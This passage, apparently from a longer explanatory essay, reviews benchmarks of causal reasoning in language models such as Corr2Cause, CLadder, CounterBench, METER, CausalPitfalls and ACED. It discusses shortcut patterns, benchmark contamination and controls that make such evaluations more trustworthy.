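Even if models only recited what they had read, that knowledge could support correct interventions. Someone who has only read that altitude affects temperature can predict that carrying a thermometer uphill will lower its reading, and that heating the air won't raise the ground. In the hospital example, the records could not supply the causal graph that the adjustment formula needs, but a doctor or a language model might. Human experts learn much of what they know about causes from textbooks and colleagues. Zečević and colleagues themselves compare the models to people who recall that higher places are colder without looking at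 any data.

Srivastava and colleagues make a similar case for science, where most studies combine familiar variables with new ones. They used a language model's proposed graph to guide a standard method that tests which variables are independent given others. On a graph of how COVID-19 affects breathing, one version of the method scored an F₁ of 0.07 with data alone, the language model scored 0.60 with names alone, and the combination scored 0.71. The researchers simulated the data from the experts' graph, so real data might help less.

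Recalled knowledge is least reliable for the specific cases and exceptions that an expert would take most care over. Knowing that temperature falls with altitude isn't enough to predict how much colder a particular hillside is, or what happens on a winter night when cold air collects in the valley. A meteorologist knows that such nights are exceptions and can measure the temperature on the hill.

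## Tests of formal causal reasoning

Asking about the causal link between altitude and temperature is a poor test of inference, because a language model can recall the answer. Tests of formal causal reasoning instead include all the necessary information in the question. Each item describes some correlations, or a causal graph with some probabilities, and asks what follows. A program can calculate the right answers and generate unlimited new items, which seems to remove the risk that a model has memorised them.

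### From correlations to causes

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Corr2Cause, a benchmark of formal causal reasoning. One example has three variables, A, B and C, and no hidden ones. A correlates with B, C correlates with B, and A is independent of C. The task is to decide whether we can infer from this that A causes B.

The answer is yes. Since A and C are independent, neither can explain the other's correlation with B, so one arrow must connect A with B and another must connect C with B. If B caused both A and C, or if one of them affected the other through B, A and C would be correlated. The only graph left is A → B ← C. This reasoning assumes that causal effects never cancel out exactly.

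Suppose that A and C correlate but become independent once B is held fixed. Three graphs fit: A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. A causes B only in the first, so the inference that A causes B is invalid.

The program that generates the items works in four steps:

1. List every distinct causal graph with two to six variables, which gives 6,325 graphs.
2. Work out which variables are independent in each graph, with or without others held fixed.
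3. Group the graphs that imply the same independences.
4. Write hypotheses about each pair of variables, such as "A directly causes B", and label a hypothesis valid only if it is true of every graph in the group.

The dataset contains about 208,000 items, of which 18.6 per cent are valid. Jin and colleagues tested 17 language models and found that all did little better than guessing. Accuracy is misleading here, because a model that always answered "invalid" would be right on about 85 per cent of the test items. Researchers therefore use the F₁ score for identifying valid items. GPT-4 scored 29.1, compared with 20.4 for random answers.

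Fine-tuned models did well on the original test items but much worse when the wording changed. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) recount in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* that the best fine-tuned model's score fell from 94.7 to 55.5 when the items were paraphrased, and that a fine-tuned GPT-3's score fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when the variables were renamed. Neither change affects what follows from the premises, so these models had learned a shortcut.

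Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar then tested two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The prompt listed the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard method that removes links between independent variables and then works out the directions of the remaining links. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6. When the researchers gave each stage of the algorithm its own prompt, the scores rose to 83.8 and 79.8.

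These models date from early 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. The comparison with GPT-4 also involves both a stronger model and a prompt that supplies the method. The results show that the models could carry out a causal procedure fairly reliably, but not that they would have chosen it themselves.

### How CLadder builds a question

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, tests all three levels of Pearl's ladder. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) explains that each problem includes the causal graph and the relevant probabilities, so a perfect causal reasoner could calculate the answer from the text.

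The generator picks one of ten question types, a graph, a story and a set of probabilities. It then fills in sentence templates and computes a yes-or-no answer. An item might look like this, with invented details:

> In a closed world, watering a plant affects whether it flowers, and nothing affects both. 30 per cent of unwatered plants flower, compared with 70 per cent of watered plants. Does watering a plant make it more likely to flower?

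Early models did poorly on such questions, and even the strongest made systematic errors about interventions and counterfactuals. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used the generator to write 9,866 new items and tested old and new models on them. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5 per cent and GPT-4 scored 71.0, where guessing would give about 50. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 scored 94.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5. Without it, they scored 81.4 and 84.4 per cent.

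Many papers have taken high scores on CLadder as evidence that language models can reason formally about causes. Clarke and colleagues argue that the models have more likely learned patterns that the benchmark's generator leaves in its questions.

### Comparing two numbers

A solver can answer the plant question quickly by comparing the first two probabilities and saying "yes" if the second is higher. If the question asks whether watering makes flowering less likely, the solver reverses the answer. Clarke and colleagues found that this rule answers CLadder's questions about the average effect of an intervention almost perfectly, even though some of them list as many as seven probabilities.

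The rule fails when a confounder reverses an association. In the hospital example, it would say that the harmful drug helps.

A fair question about that hospital would have to give separate recovery rates for mild and severe cases, because the drug's effect can't be calculated without them. The rule's answer would then depend on the order of the numbers. If the question first gave the rates for severe cases without and with the drug, the rule would compare 20 with 10 per cent and correctly conclude that the drug does harm. If it first gave the rates for untreated severe and mild cases, the rule would compare 20 with 60 per cent and get the wrong answer. Since the rule almost always works on CLadder, few of CLadder's questions about average effects can contain this kind of trap.

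Clarke and colleagues found other patterns in the generator's code. One question type concerns collider bias, the selection effect that makes flat batteries and broken starters correlate among cars that will not start. Each item states such a correlation and asks whether one variable affects the other. Whatever the correlation, the correct answer is always no, or always yes if the question is whether one variable does *not* affect the other.

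In the "easy" version of CLadder, the causal effects in each story consistently point the same way, so a model can often predict the answer by recognising the story. The "hard" version reverses these directions.

### What a random forest can do

To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were only features of each question, such as its length, the first, second and last probabilities, whether the first is larger than the second, and whether phrases like "increase" or "less likely" appear. It correctly answered 86.8 per cent of the questions held back from training.

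The average hides large differences between question types. The table gives some of them, in percentages:

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
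| Whether to adjust for a variable | 62.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

A deterministic counterfactual asks what would have happened in a system whose equations involve no chance.

The forest shows that a score in the high eighties on CLadder requires no causal reasoning, but it doesn't show how a language model gets its score. Some of the forest's features are also less superficial than they sound. In the plant example, there is no confounder, so P(Y|do(x)) equals P(Y|x), and comparing the two probabilities is the correct causal calculation. It would still be correct if watering worked partly by strengthening the roots, because that is part of its total effect. On such items, a perfect causal reasoner and the forest would do the same thing, so a correct answer can't distinguish them.

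Results by question type are more informative, and they fit the hypothesis of learned patterns badly. Collider questions have the easiest pattern, and the forest got every one right. If GPT-5.6 Sol had learned the generator's patterns in training, it should have done very well on these questions, but it got only 69.7 per cent right. On deterministic counterfactuals, where the forest could do no better than chance, both reasoning models were right more than 93 per cent of the time. Those answers must depend on something other than the forest's features, possibly subtler patterns in the text.

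GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the easy version of CLadder (94.2 per cent) as on the hard one (94.5 per cent). A model that had memorised which answer goes with which story would do well on one and badly on the other. GPT-5.5 did equally well on versions with nonsense words and with relationships that defy common sense, so it doesn't seem to depend on familiar stories when given the full question.

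### Exposure to the benchmark

Models could easily have seen CLadder in training. Researchers have copied its questions into many public repositories, and Clarke and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style without being asked. Newer models score higher on the benchmark, but they are also more capable in general and have had more chances to see it, so the trend doesn't show which of these explains the improvement.

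To measure the effect of exposure, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52 and 64 per cent. All four passed 80 per cent after 2,000 labelled examples and 94 per cent after 16,000. The small and large models improved at about the same rate, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were learning superficial features.

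Exposure is therefore enough to produce a high score, but it may not be the reason for GPT-5.5's score. Switching on reasoning raised that score by 13 points. Knowledge of the generator's patterns doesn't obviously explain the gain, since a model could apply most of them without reasoning.

### Questions with parts missing

Deleting parts of the question can also show what a model relies on. When Clarke and colleagues removed the background, the causal graph, or both, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although a formal derivation needs the graph. When they removed the first probability, the second, or all of them, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues argue that a causal reasoner should have fallen to 50 per cent.

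That expectation is too strict, because when one number is missing, the other still carries information. Suppose both probabilities are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100 per cent, and only the 70 per cent flowering rate for watered plants is visible. The missing rate is lower with probability 0.7, so "yes" is the better guess. Averaged over every possible value of the visible number, the best guess would be right 75 per cent of the time, 25 points above chance.

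This can't explain the scores when all the numbers are missing, but prior knowledge might. Someone who has to answer yes or no can guess that watering helps plants flower. Clarke and colleagues generated their items from ordinary stories, so a model could make many such guesses from causal facts it learned in training.

The missing graph has a similar explanation, since a reader can often infer much of it from the numbers and names that remain. For example, if a question about a drug lists recovery rates separately for mild and severe cases, along with the share of patients who have the mild form, a statistician could guess that severity is a confounder.

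These deletions show that the models can do without information that was supposed to be essential, but not that they ignore it when it is there. A better version of the experiment would use invented words for the variables and allow the answer "cannot be determined", which a model that reasons from the premises should choose when they are insufficient. Above-chance accuracy on nonsense items with no numbers would be much stronger evidence of patterns left by the generator.

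Clarke and colleagues also deleted tokens (words or parts of words) one at a time and asked GPT-5.2 each question 100 times. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to about zero. On a nearly identical question, accuracy started at 8 per cent, and removing any one of several tokens raised it to nearly 100 per cent.

GPT-5.2's answers were more erratic than a person's would be, but the model seems to have given them without reasoning. The questions asked for an overall probability, which takes some arithmetic. Without reasoning, it got 74.9 per cent of this question type right, compared with 99.1 per cent when it could reason first. The fragility may therefore belong more to its immediate answers than to the method it uses when it reasons.

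### CounterBench

Models that have learned to reason about causes should also do well on a similar test from a different source. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. When the benchmark first appeared, models did about as well as guessing. In the new tests, the commercial models still scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, while the random forest scored 79.1 per cent.

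The models had to answer in one word, but letting them reason first made little difference to their scores. GPT-5.5 scored 51.9 per cent without reasoning and 50.3 with it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.3 without it and 52.1 with it.

Other researchers got very different results. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports these scores on CounterBench:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.7% |
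| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 76.7% |

GPT-5.5's scores in the two studies differ by more than 30 points, and the cause is unknown. The studies may have differed in their prompts, choice of questions or methods of reading the models' answers. The official answers are probably not at fault, because the forest could not have matched faulty answers 79 per cent of the time. The one-word prompt may have led models to give the same answer to nearly every question, which would score about 50 per cent on a balanced test however capable the model was. Reporting how often each model answered "yes" would show whether this happened.

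Until someone explains the gap, the near-chance scores are not good evidence that success on CLadder fails to generalise. They also pose a problem for the hypothesis of learned patterns. The open models that Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned on CLadder scored between 59 and 72 per cent on CounterBench, up from about 50, so what they learned from CLadder partly carried over. If GPT-5.5 owed its CLadder score to the same kind of exposure, it should have gained on CounterBench too. Clarke and colleagues accept that the frontier models don't seem to rely on the same transferable features as the forest.

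Puzzlingly, the forest did no better than guessing on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals but did well on CounterBench, another benchmark of counterfactual questions. CounterBench probably has its own patterns that the forest can exploit, in which case it is a weak check on CLadder.

### Why new questions are not enough

CLadder's patterns show a weakness in generated benchmarks, even if they don't explain the scores of today's best models. A generator can produce new questions, but they come from the same templates and formulas as the published ones, so testing on them is an i.i.d. test. A model can't pass such a test by memorising individual answers, but it can still use any shortcut that works across the generator's output.

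*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in other fields. Soft contamination occurs when training examples pose the same problem as a test item in different words. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, Olmo 3, on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by just as much on the half the model had not seen. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise.

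Even light exposure can produce the effect. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items are reworded duplicates of benchmark items. Fine-tuning on data with that share of duplicates raised scores on unseen MuSR items by 10 to 11 points. Developers' data-cleaning filters caught few such duplicates, and the best single method removed 6.5 per cent.

The control benchmarks were imperfect. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the control for MuSR, so that benchmark might have been too hard to show any improvement. But fine-tuning on texts that were only similar in topic to MuSR items barely changed the score, which suggests that the gain came from the problems themselves.

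*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) treated exposure as an intervention. Each of 2,048 new programming tasks depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the question. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half of the tasks and another copy on the facts for the other half. Every task therefore had both an exposed and an unexposed result, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not explain any gap between the two.

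Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Paraphrasing the tasks left the effect almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. More thorough changes to the names and structure of the data reduced it to between 2.8 and 5.6 points. Rewording a benchmark is not enough to undo contamination. These effect sizes don't apply to CLadder, because Singh used facts that could only be memorised, while a model can in principle derive CLadder's answers.

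### Controls that help

The simplest control is to train a basic classifier on the benchmark's public items and report its score next to the language models'. A high score shows that the benchmark has shortcuts. A low score is only weak evidence that it has none, because the classifier can detect only patterns that its features capture. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) used single words and pairs of words to predict the answers to many benchmarks, and often succeeded. According to Clarke and colleagues, that work rated CLadder among the benchmarks least open to such shortcuts. But counting words cannot reveal which of two numbers is larger, so the method missed the pattern that the random forest later exploited.

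The classifier also learns any mistakes in the official answers. On questions about the effect on those who were treated, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 88.3 and 88.6 per cent with reasoning, while the forest scored 99.0. If the three models missed the same questions, someone should check whether those questions are ambiguous or wrongly marked.

Another option is to alter published questions. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) convert a question into a short program, change the program, run it to get the new answer, and translate the result back into words. On CLadder and three other benchmarks, scores fell as the changes became deeper. A fall after a simple change of numbers suggests that the model had relied on something specific to the original question. But the deepest changes also make the question harder by adding an assumption or a step, so even a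 model that reasons without shortcuts might do worse.

Researchers can also assess more than a model's final yes or no. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, check whether the causal expression a model writes is equivalent to the correct one. They use the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for when a causal graph allows dropping an observation, dropping an intervention, or exchanging one for the other. For example, P(F|do(A), do(B)) equals P(F|do(B)) if A has no effect on F once B is set. If the answer key gives the shorter expression, a marker who only compares text would mark the longer one wrong.

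On CLadder, this check raised the measured accuracy of the small model Mistral-7B from 58 to 94 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote an acceptable expression 90 per cent of the time, but it got only 55.7 per cent of the yes-or-no answers right in Clarke and colleagues' test. The prompts and questions differed, but the gap suggests that naming the right quantity is much easier than working out its value. He and colleagues check expressions of the form P(Y|do(X), Z), and writing one mostly means translating the question into symbols. Checking the derivation that follows would be a harder test.

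Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the generator and its output private, so that no model can learn its patterns in training. Even then, a model can still answer some of the questions with a general shortcut, such as comparing the first two numbers.

The most direct control for such shortcuts is to include questions on which they give the wrong answer, as HANS did for word overlap. For CLadder, that would mean choosing many graphs and probabilities like those in the hospital example, where the association and the effect have opposite signs, and varying the order of the numbers. The set should also include questions where comparing the two recovery rates gives the right answer, since otherwise a model could succeed by always reversing the comparison. With equal numbers of both kinds, a model that only compared the rates would score 50 per cent, and one that used the graph to decide when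 to adjust could score 100.

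## Tests that require using or gathering causal evidence

While CLadder supplies the causal graph and the probabilities, other tests require the model to find the causal information itself, in a passage of text, in a table of data or by running experiments. This makes it harder for the model to exploit the layout of a question, but other shortcuts remain.

### One passage, three levels of question

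*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 4,145 passages with a question at every level of Pearl's ladder. In one passage, a clot blocked a patient's artery and starved the heart muscle of blood, and the muscle gradually died during four hours without treatment. The passage also explains that a procedure called PCI reopens blocked vessels. The first question asks what starved the muscle of blood, the second asks what PCI would do, and the third asks whether less muscle would have died if an initial screening had found the blockage.

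To stop models from answering from memory, the researchers gave three language models each pair of events without the passage and kept only the pairs that all three classified as having no inherent causal link. The four wrong options for each question block other shortcuts. Some are true but irrelevant facts from the passage, while others reverse cause and effect, contradict the passage or add claims it doesn't support.

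| | Cause in the text | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Newer models may do better. Li and colleagues call the first level "causal discovery", but it is easier than that sounds because the passage may state the cause outright.

The lower scores at the upper levels partly reflect failures to keep to the passage, rather than poor causal reasoning. About half of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers to counterfactual questions were options with unsupported claims. In the heart example, the claim that PCI would halve the patient's risk of death might be medically reasonable, but nothing in the passage supports it. A model could choose that option and still understand what the procedure does.

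### Updating beliefs after an intervention

An earlier test describes a causal graph in words and checks whether the model can identify which arrows an intervention removes. For example, if A causes both B and C, setting B from outside removes only the arrow from A to B. Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, counted a model as correct only if its answers were right both before and after the intervention. When the variables were named with random letters, GPT-4-turbo scored between 93 and 100 per cent, depending on the graph and the intervention.

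A model could get many of these questions right by repeating the arrows listed in the prompt, since most interventions don't change the arrow being asked about. Kasetty and colleagues therefore separately scored the questions whose answers the intervention changes, and the GPT-4 models still got at least 80 per cent of them right.

GPT-4-turbo did worse when the prompt reversed one of the familiar Tübingen pairs, for example by stating that temperature causes altitude. It scored 57 per cent on these, compared with 90 per cent on ordinary names from the collection. Each figure comes from only 15 sets of names. The model may also have rejected the false premise, which this scoring rule can't distinguish from a failure to update. Kasetty and colleagues also describe an older experiment by Binz and Schulz, in which GPT-3, unlike people, was poor at working out what an intervention implied.

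### Two causes with one effect

In the earlier example of cars that will not start, suppose that a flat battery and a broken starter are the only possible causes, and that each independently affects 10 per cent of all cars. Then 53 per cent of the cars that will not start have a broken starter. If the battery is charged, the starter must be broken. If the battery is flat, it already accounts for the failure, so the chance of a broken starter falls back to 10 per cent, an effect psychologists call explaining away.

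*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with 48 students on problems with this structure. In one story, urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Given the states of some variables, the students and models rated the probability of another from 0 to 100.

The students explained away only weakly. They also had an associative bias, judging one cause more likely when the other was present even when they knew nothing about the effect. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro shifted their ratings in the wrong direction and had a stronger associative bias than the students. The models' ratings also depended more on the topic than the students' did, which suggests that training text about economics or the weather influenced them.

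These stories don't specify how common or how strong the causes are, so researchers can use them to check the pattern of ratings but not whether a given rating is correct. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave the same problems to more than 20 mostly newer models. Most of the models explained away strongly and treated the causes as independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern hardly changed when the researchers replaced the variable names with random strings or added irrelevant text, so the model was probably not relying on facts about the topic.

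Most of the models also treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones, while people allowed for unmentioned causes. That makes people look worse on this test, but it might help them outside it. The students' bias also matters because, as with adversarial images, an error that people make too is weak evidence that a neural network lacks a causal representation.

### Data that contain a trap

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CausalPitfalls, a benchmark with 75 simulated datasets of more than 500 rows each. Some are like the hospital example, with a drug that seems to help overall but harms both younger and older patients. Others contain selection bias, which can, for example, make two unrelated diseases appear related among hospital patients.

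Every question comes in five versions. In the misleading drug example, the easiest version identifies the confounder and includes an instruction to adjust for it, while the hardest contains only the question of whether the treatment affects the outcome. A model that can only follow instructions should do worse on versions with fewer hints.

The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 43 per cent when it could write and run code. On the hardest versions it scored 33 per cent with code and 18 per cent without. A language model did the marking, and its marks differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 11 per cent of the maximum. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

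Du and colleagues also tested whether a drink's name could override data about its effects. They named the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" and supplied data in which it was either beneficial or harmful, which made four cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the name every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, the average expected from random guessing.

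The main benchmark would not work without any variable names, because a solver can't tell from the numbers alone which variables to adjust for. It has to know, for example, that a drug can't change a patient's age but a disease can put someone in hospital. A good score therefore requires both causal knowledge and analysis of the data.

### ACED-Bench: repairing a greenhouse

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose what evidence to gather. In the main part, ACED-REPAIR, the output of a simulated system such as a greenhouse or data centre has fallen, and the agent must find out why and recommend a fix. It receives a list of about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals, and can run up to 15 experiments. It can measure 400 units as they are, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It can also analyse the data with code, but it remembers earlier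 turns only through its own notes and the stored data.

The benchmark uses realistic names but assigns their causal roles at random, so knowing how greenhouses work doesn't reveal the faulty control. Each of its nine causal structures is designed to make a different kind of fix based on correlations alone fail.

In one greenhouse, irrigation runs 12.1 times a day, far below the best setting of 25.6. The shortfall damages the leaves and lowers the yield through several hidden steps. Soil moisture and canopy temperature also correlate with yield, but only because of a confounder, the crop's planting group. Three other treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause.

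An agent that only took measurements might blame soil moisture. To find the cause, it has to change the irrigation by itself and see whether the yield responds. It also has to find the right amount, because the score is the share of the possible improvement that its fix achieves:

benefit = (result with the agent's fix − result with no change) / (result with the best fix − result with no change)

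A fix passes if its benefit, the fraction of the possible gain in yield that it achieves, is at least 0.9. In this greenhouse, the best irrigation setting raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week. If 1,040 is the best possible result, a passing fix must raise the yield to at least 690 + 0.9 × 350 = 1,005.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the loss is proportional to the distance from the best setting. A trial with 20 irrigations a day would yield about 895, and one with 30 would yield about 926. Both are much better than 690, but their benefits are only 0.59 and 0.67. To pass, the agent must get within about 1.35 irrigations a day of the best setting, so it would need more trials.

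The agent must also explain the fault. In this example, it should name leaf damage as the marker of the hidden cause, list soil moisture and canopy temperature as misleading signals, and state that more irrigation helps. It needs an average mark of at least 0.8 across these three answers. An agent that listed only one of the two misleading signals would still pass, with (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83, but one that named the wrong marker would score at most 0.67 and fail.

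The table gives averages over three runs on 54 systems for the leading models, and the result of a simple scripted procedure:

| | Working fix | Working fix and correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 17% |
| Scripted procedure | 51% | – |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models passed both checks in less than 4 per cent of systems. No model fixed more than 6 per cent of the systems with two independent causes, or of those where a treatment helps one subgroup and harms another.

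Chen and colleagues traced how far each attempt got. In their first runs, the two GPT-6 models individually tested a control that acts on the true cause in more than 90 per cent of systems. But they tried a working fix in half or fewer, usually because they lacked a second control or the right dose. Across all twelve models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95 per cent of the time, so most failures came from not finding one. Giving GPT-6 Astra the full history of its work raised its rate of passing both checks from 41 to 56 per cent.

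The scripted procedure measures the system once, ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tries raising and lowering each of the top three, and then adjusts how much it changes the best one. It has no understanding of greenhouses and explains the faults poorly, yet it finds nearly as many fixes as the best model. Since trial and error can find a working fix, a fix alone is weak evidence that an agent understands the system.

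In the other part of the benchmark, ACED-QUERY, the question specifies which effect or decision to investigate. Claude Opus 5.5 answered up to 94 per cent of the main questions correctly, and a purpose-built statistical procedure answered 96 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 90 per cent, although it almost never succeeded at repairs. Answering a specified causal question seems much easier than working out what to investigate, but the two parts also use different kinds of simulated system.

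Chen and colleagues found that hiding the variable names barely changed how well models could guess without data. But one shortcut remains in ten of ACED-QUERY's 70 main questions, which ask for a list of causes or effects. The correct list is empty for seven of the ten, so always answering "none" would score 70 per cent on these questions.

### Choosing the right comparison

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the direct causes of an outcome when each observation and experiment has a price and the variable names are random strings. In the earlier example of viral exposure, infection and a positive test, an agent would have to hold infection fixed to discover that exposure has no direct effect on the test.

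Given data from properly controlled experiments, a mid-range model found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. With the same amount of data from experiments that let the other variables change, it succeeded in 9. Agents also ran their own experiments on systems with linear equations, and Liu and colleagues attributed 94 per cent of the classified errors in those runs to experimental design.

That label covers failures to analyse existing data as well as poor choices of experiment. In 80 per cent of the linear episodes with stored observations, the agents already had enough data to identify the direct causes but did not do the necessary analysis. Their main weakness may be in recognising which comparison would answer the question, whether it requires a new experiment or only a calculation.

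Conventional algorithms can beat some language models at this kind of task. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) reports an F₁ score of 42.7 per cent for the PC algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions, compared with 31.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22.9 for GPT-5.4 and 23.6 for random graphs. The paper presents these results as a check on the benchmark's calibration, since random graphs should not score so well.

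### What success would show

Success on these tests might be evidence that a model gives correct answers, that it has a method that works on new causal structures, or that it contains an internal causal model.

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can make correct predictions about a system without describing its causal structure correctly. An agent studies measurements of crystals and predicts the resonance frequency of a new crystal that obeys the same hidden equations. It also writes down the causal graph it believes is correct. On systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92 per cent of the time from observations alone, but its graphs had an F₁ of only 0.47. When it could also experiment, its accuracy was 80 per cent and its graphs had an F₁ of 0.80. Predicting the frequency doesn't require knowing how the other properties affect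 one another, so a correct prediction can't show whether the agent knows the rest of the system.

METER and CausalPitfalls mainly support the first claim. They test whether a model can use evidence from a passage or a dataset. However, CausalPitfalls uses well-known statistical traps, so a model may have learned a separate remedy for each.

Testing the second claim requires new structures as well as new names. The problems about two causes always use the same graph, though some versions have random names. Kasetty and colleagues use three graphs. ACED-REPAIR and CausaLab generate hidden systems that an agent can't look up, which makes them better tests of a general method. But all the systems in ACED-REPAIR come from nine published structures, and a model trained on them could learn a routine for each. A stronger test would let developers use seven of the structures and keep the other two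 secret until the evaluation. If an agent reliably found the effects of interventions in systems with the secret structures, it would be reasonable to call that causal reasoning, regardless of how the network did it.

None of these tests establishes the third claim. A written graph or explanation is another output, and an agent may have produced it with a standard algorithm in its code. Li and colleagues looked inside some smaller open models and estimated how strongly each part of the passage influenced the chosen option. They found that the relevant evidence had less influence on answers to intervention and counterfactual questions than on answers to questions about stated causes. This measures how much the model uses the evidence, but not whether it represents variables and mechanisms.

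To test for an internal causal model, researchers would have to edit the network's activity, as in the Othello experiment. In the greenhouse, they could try to change how the network represents the effect of irrigation, then check whether its predictions and next experiment change to match. They would also have to control what is in the agent's notes, because an agent that had written "more irrigation raises the yield" could read the answer there.
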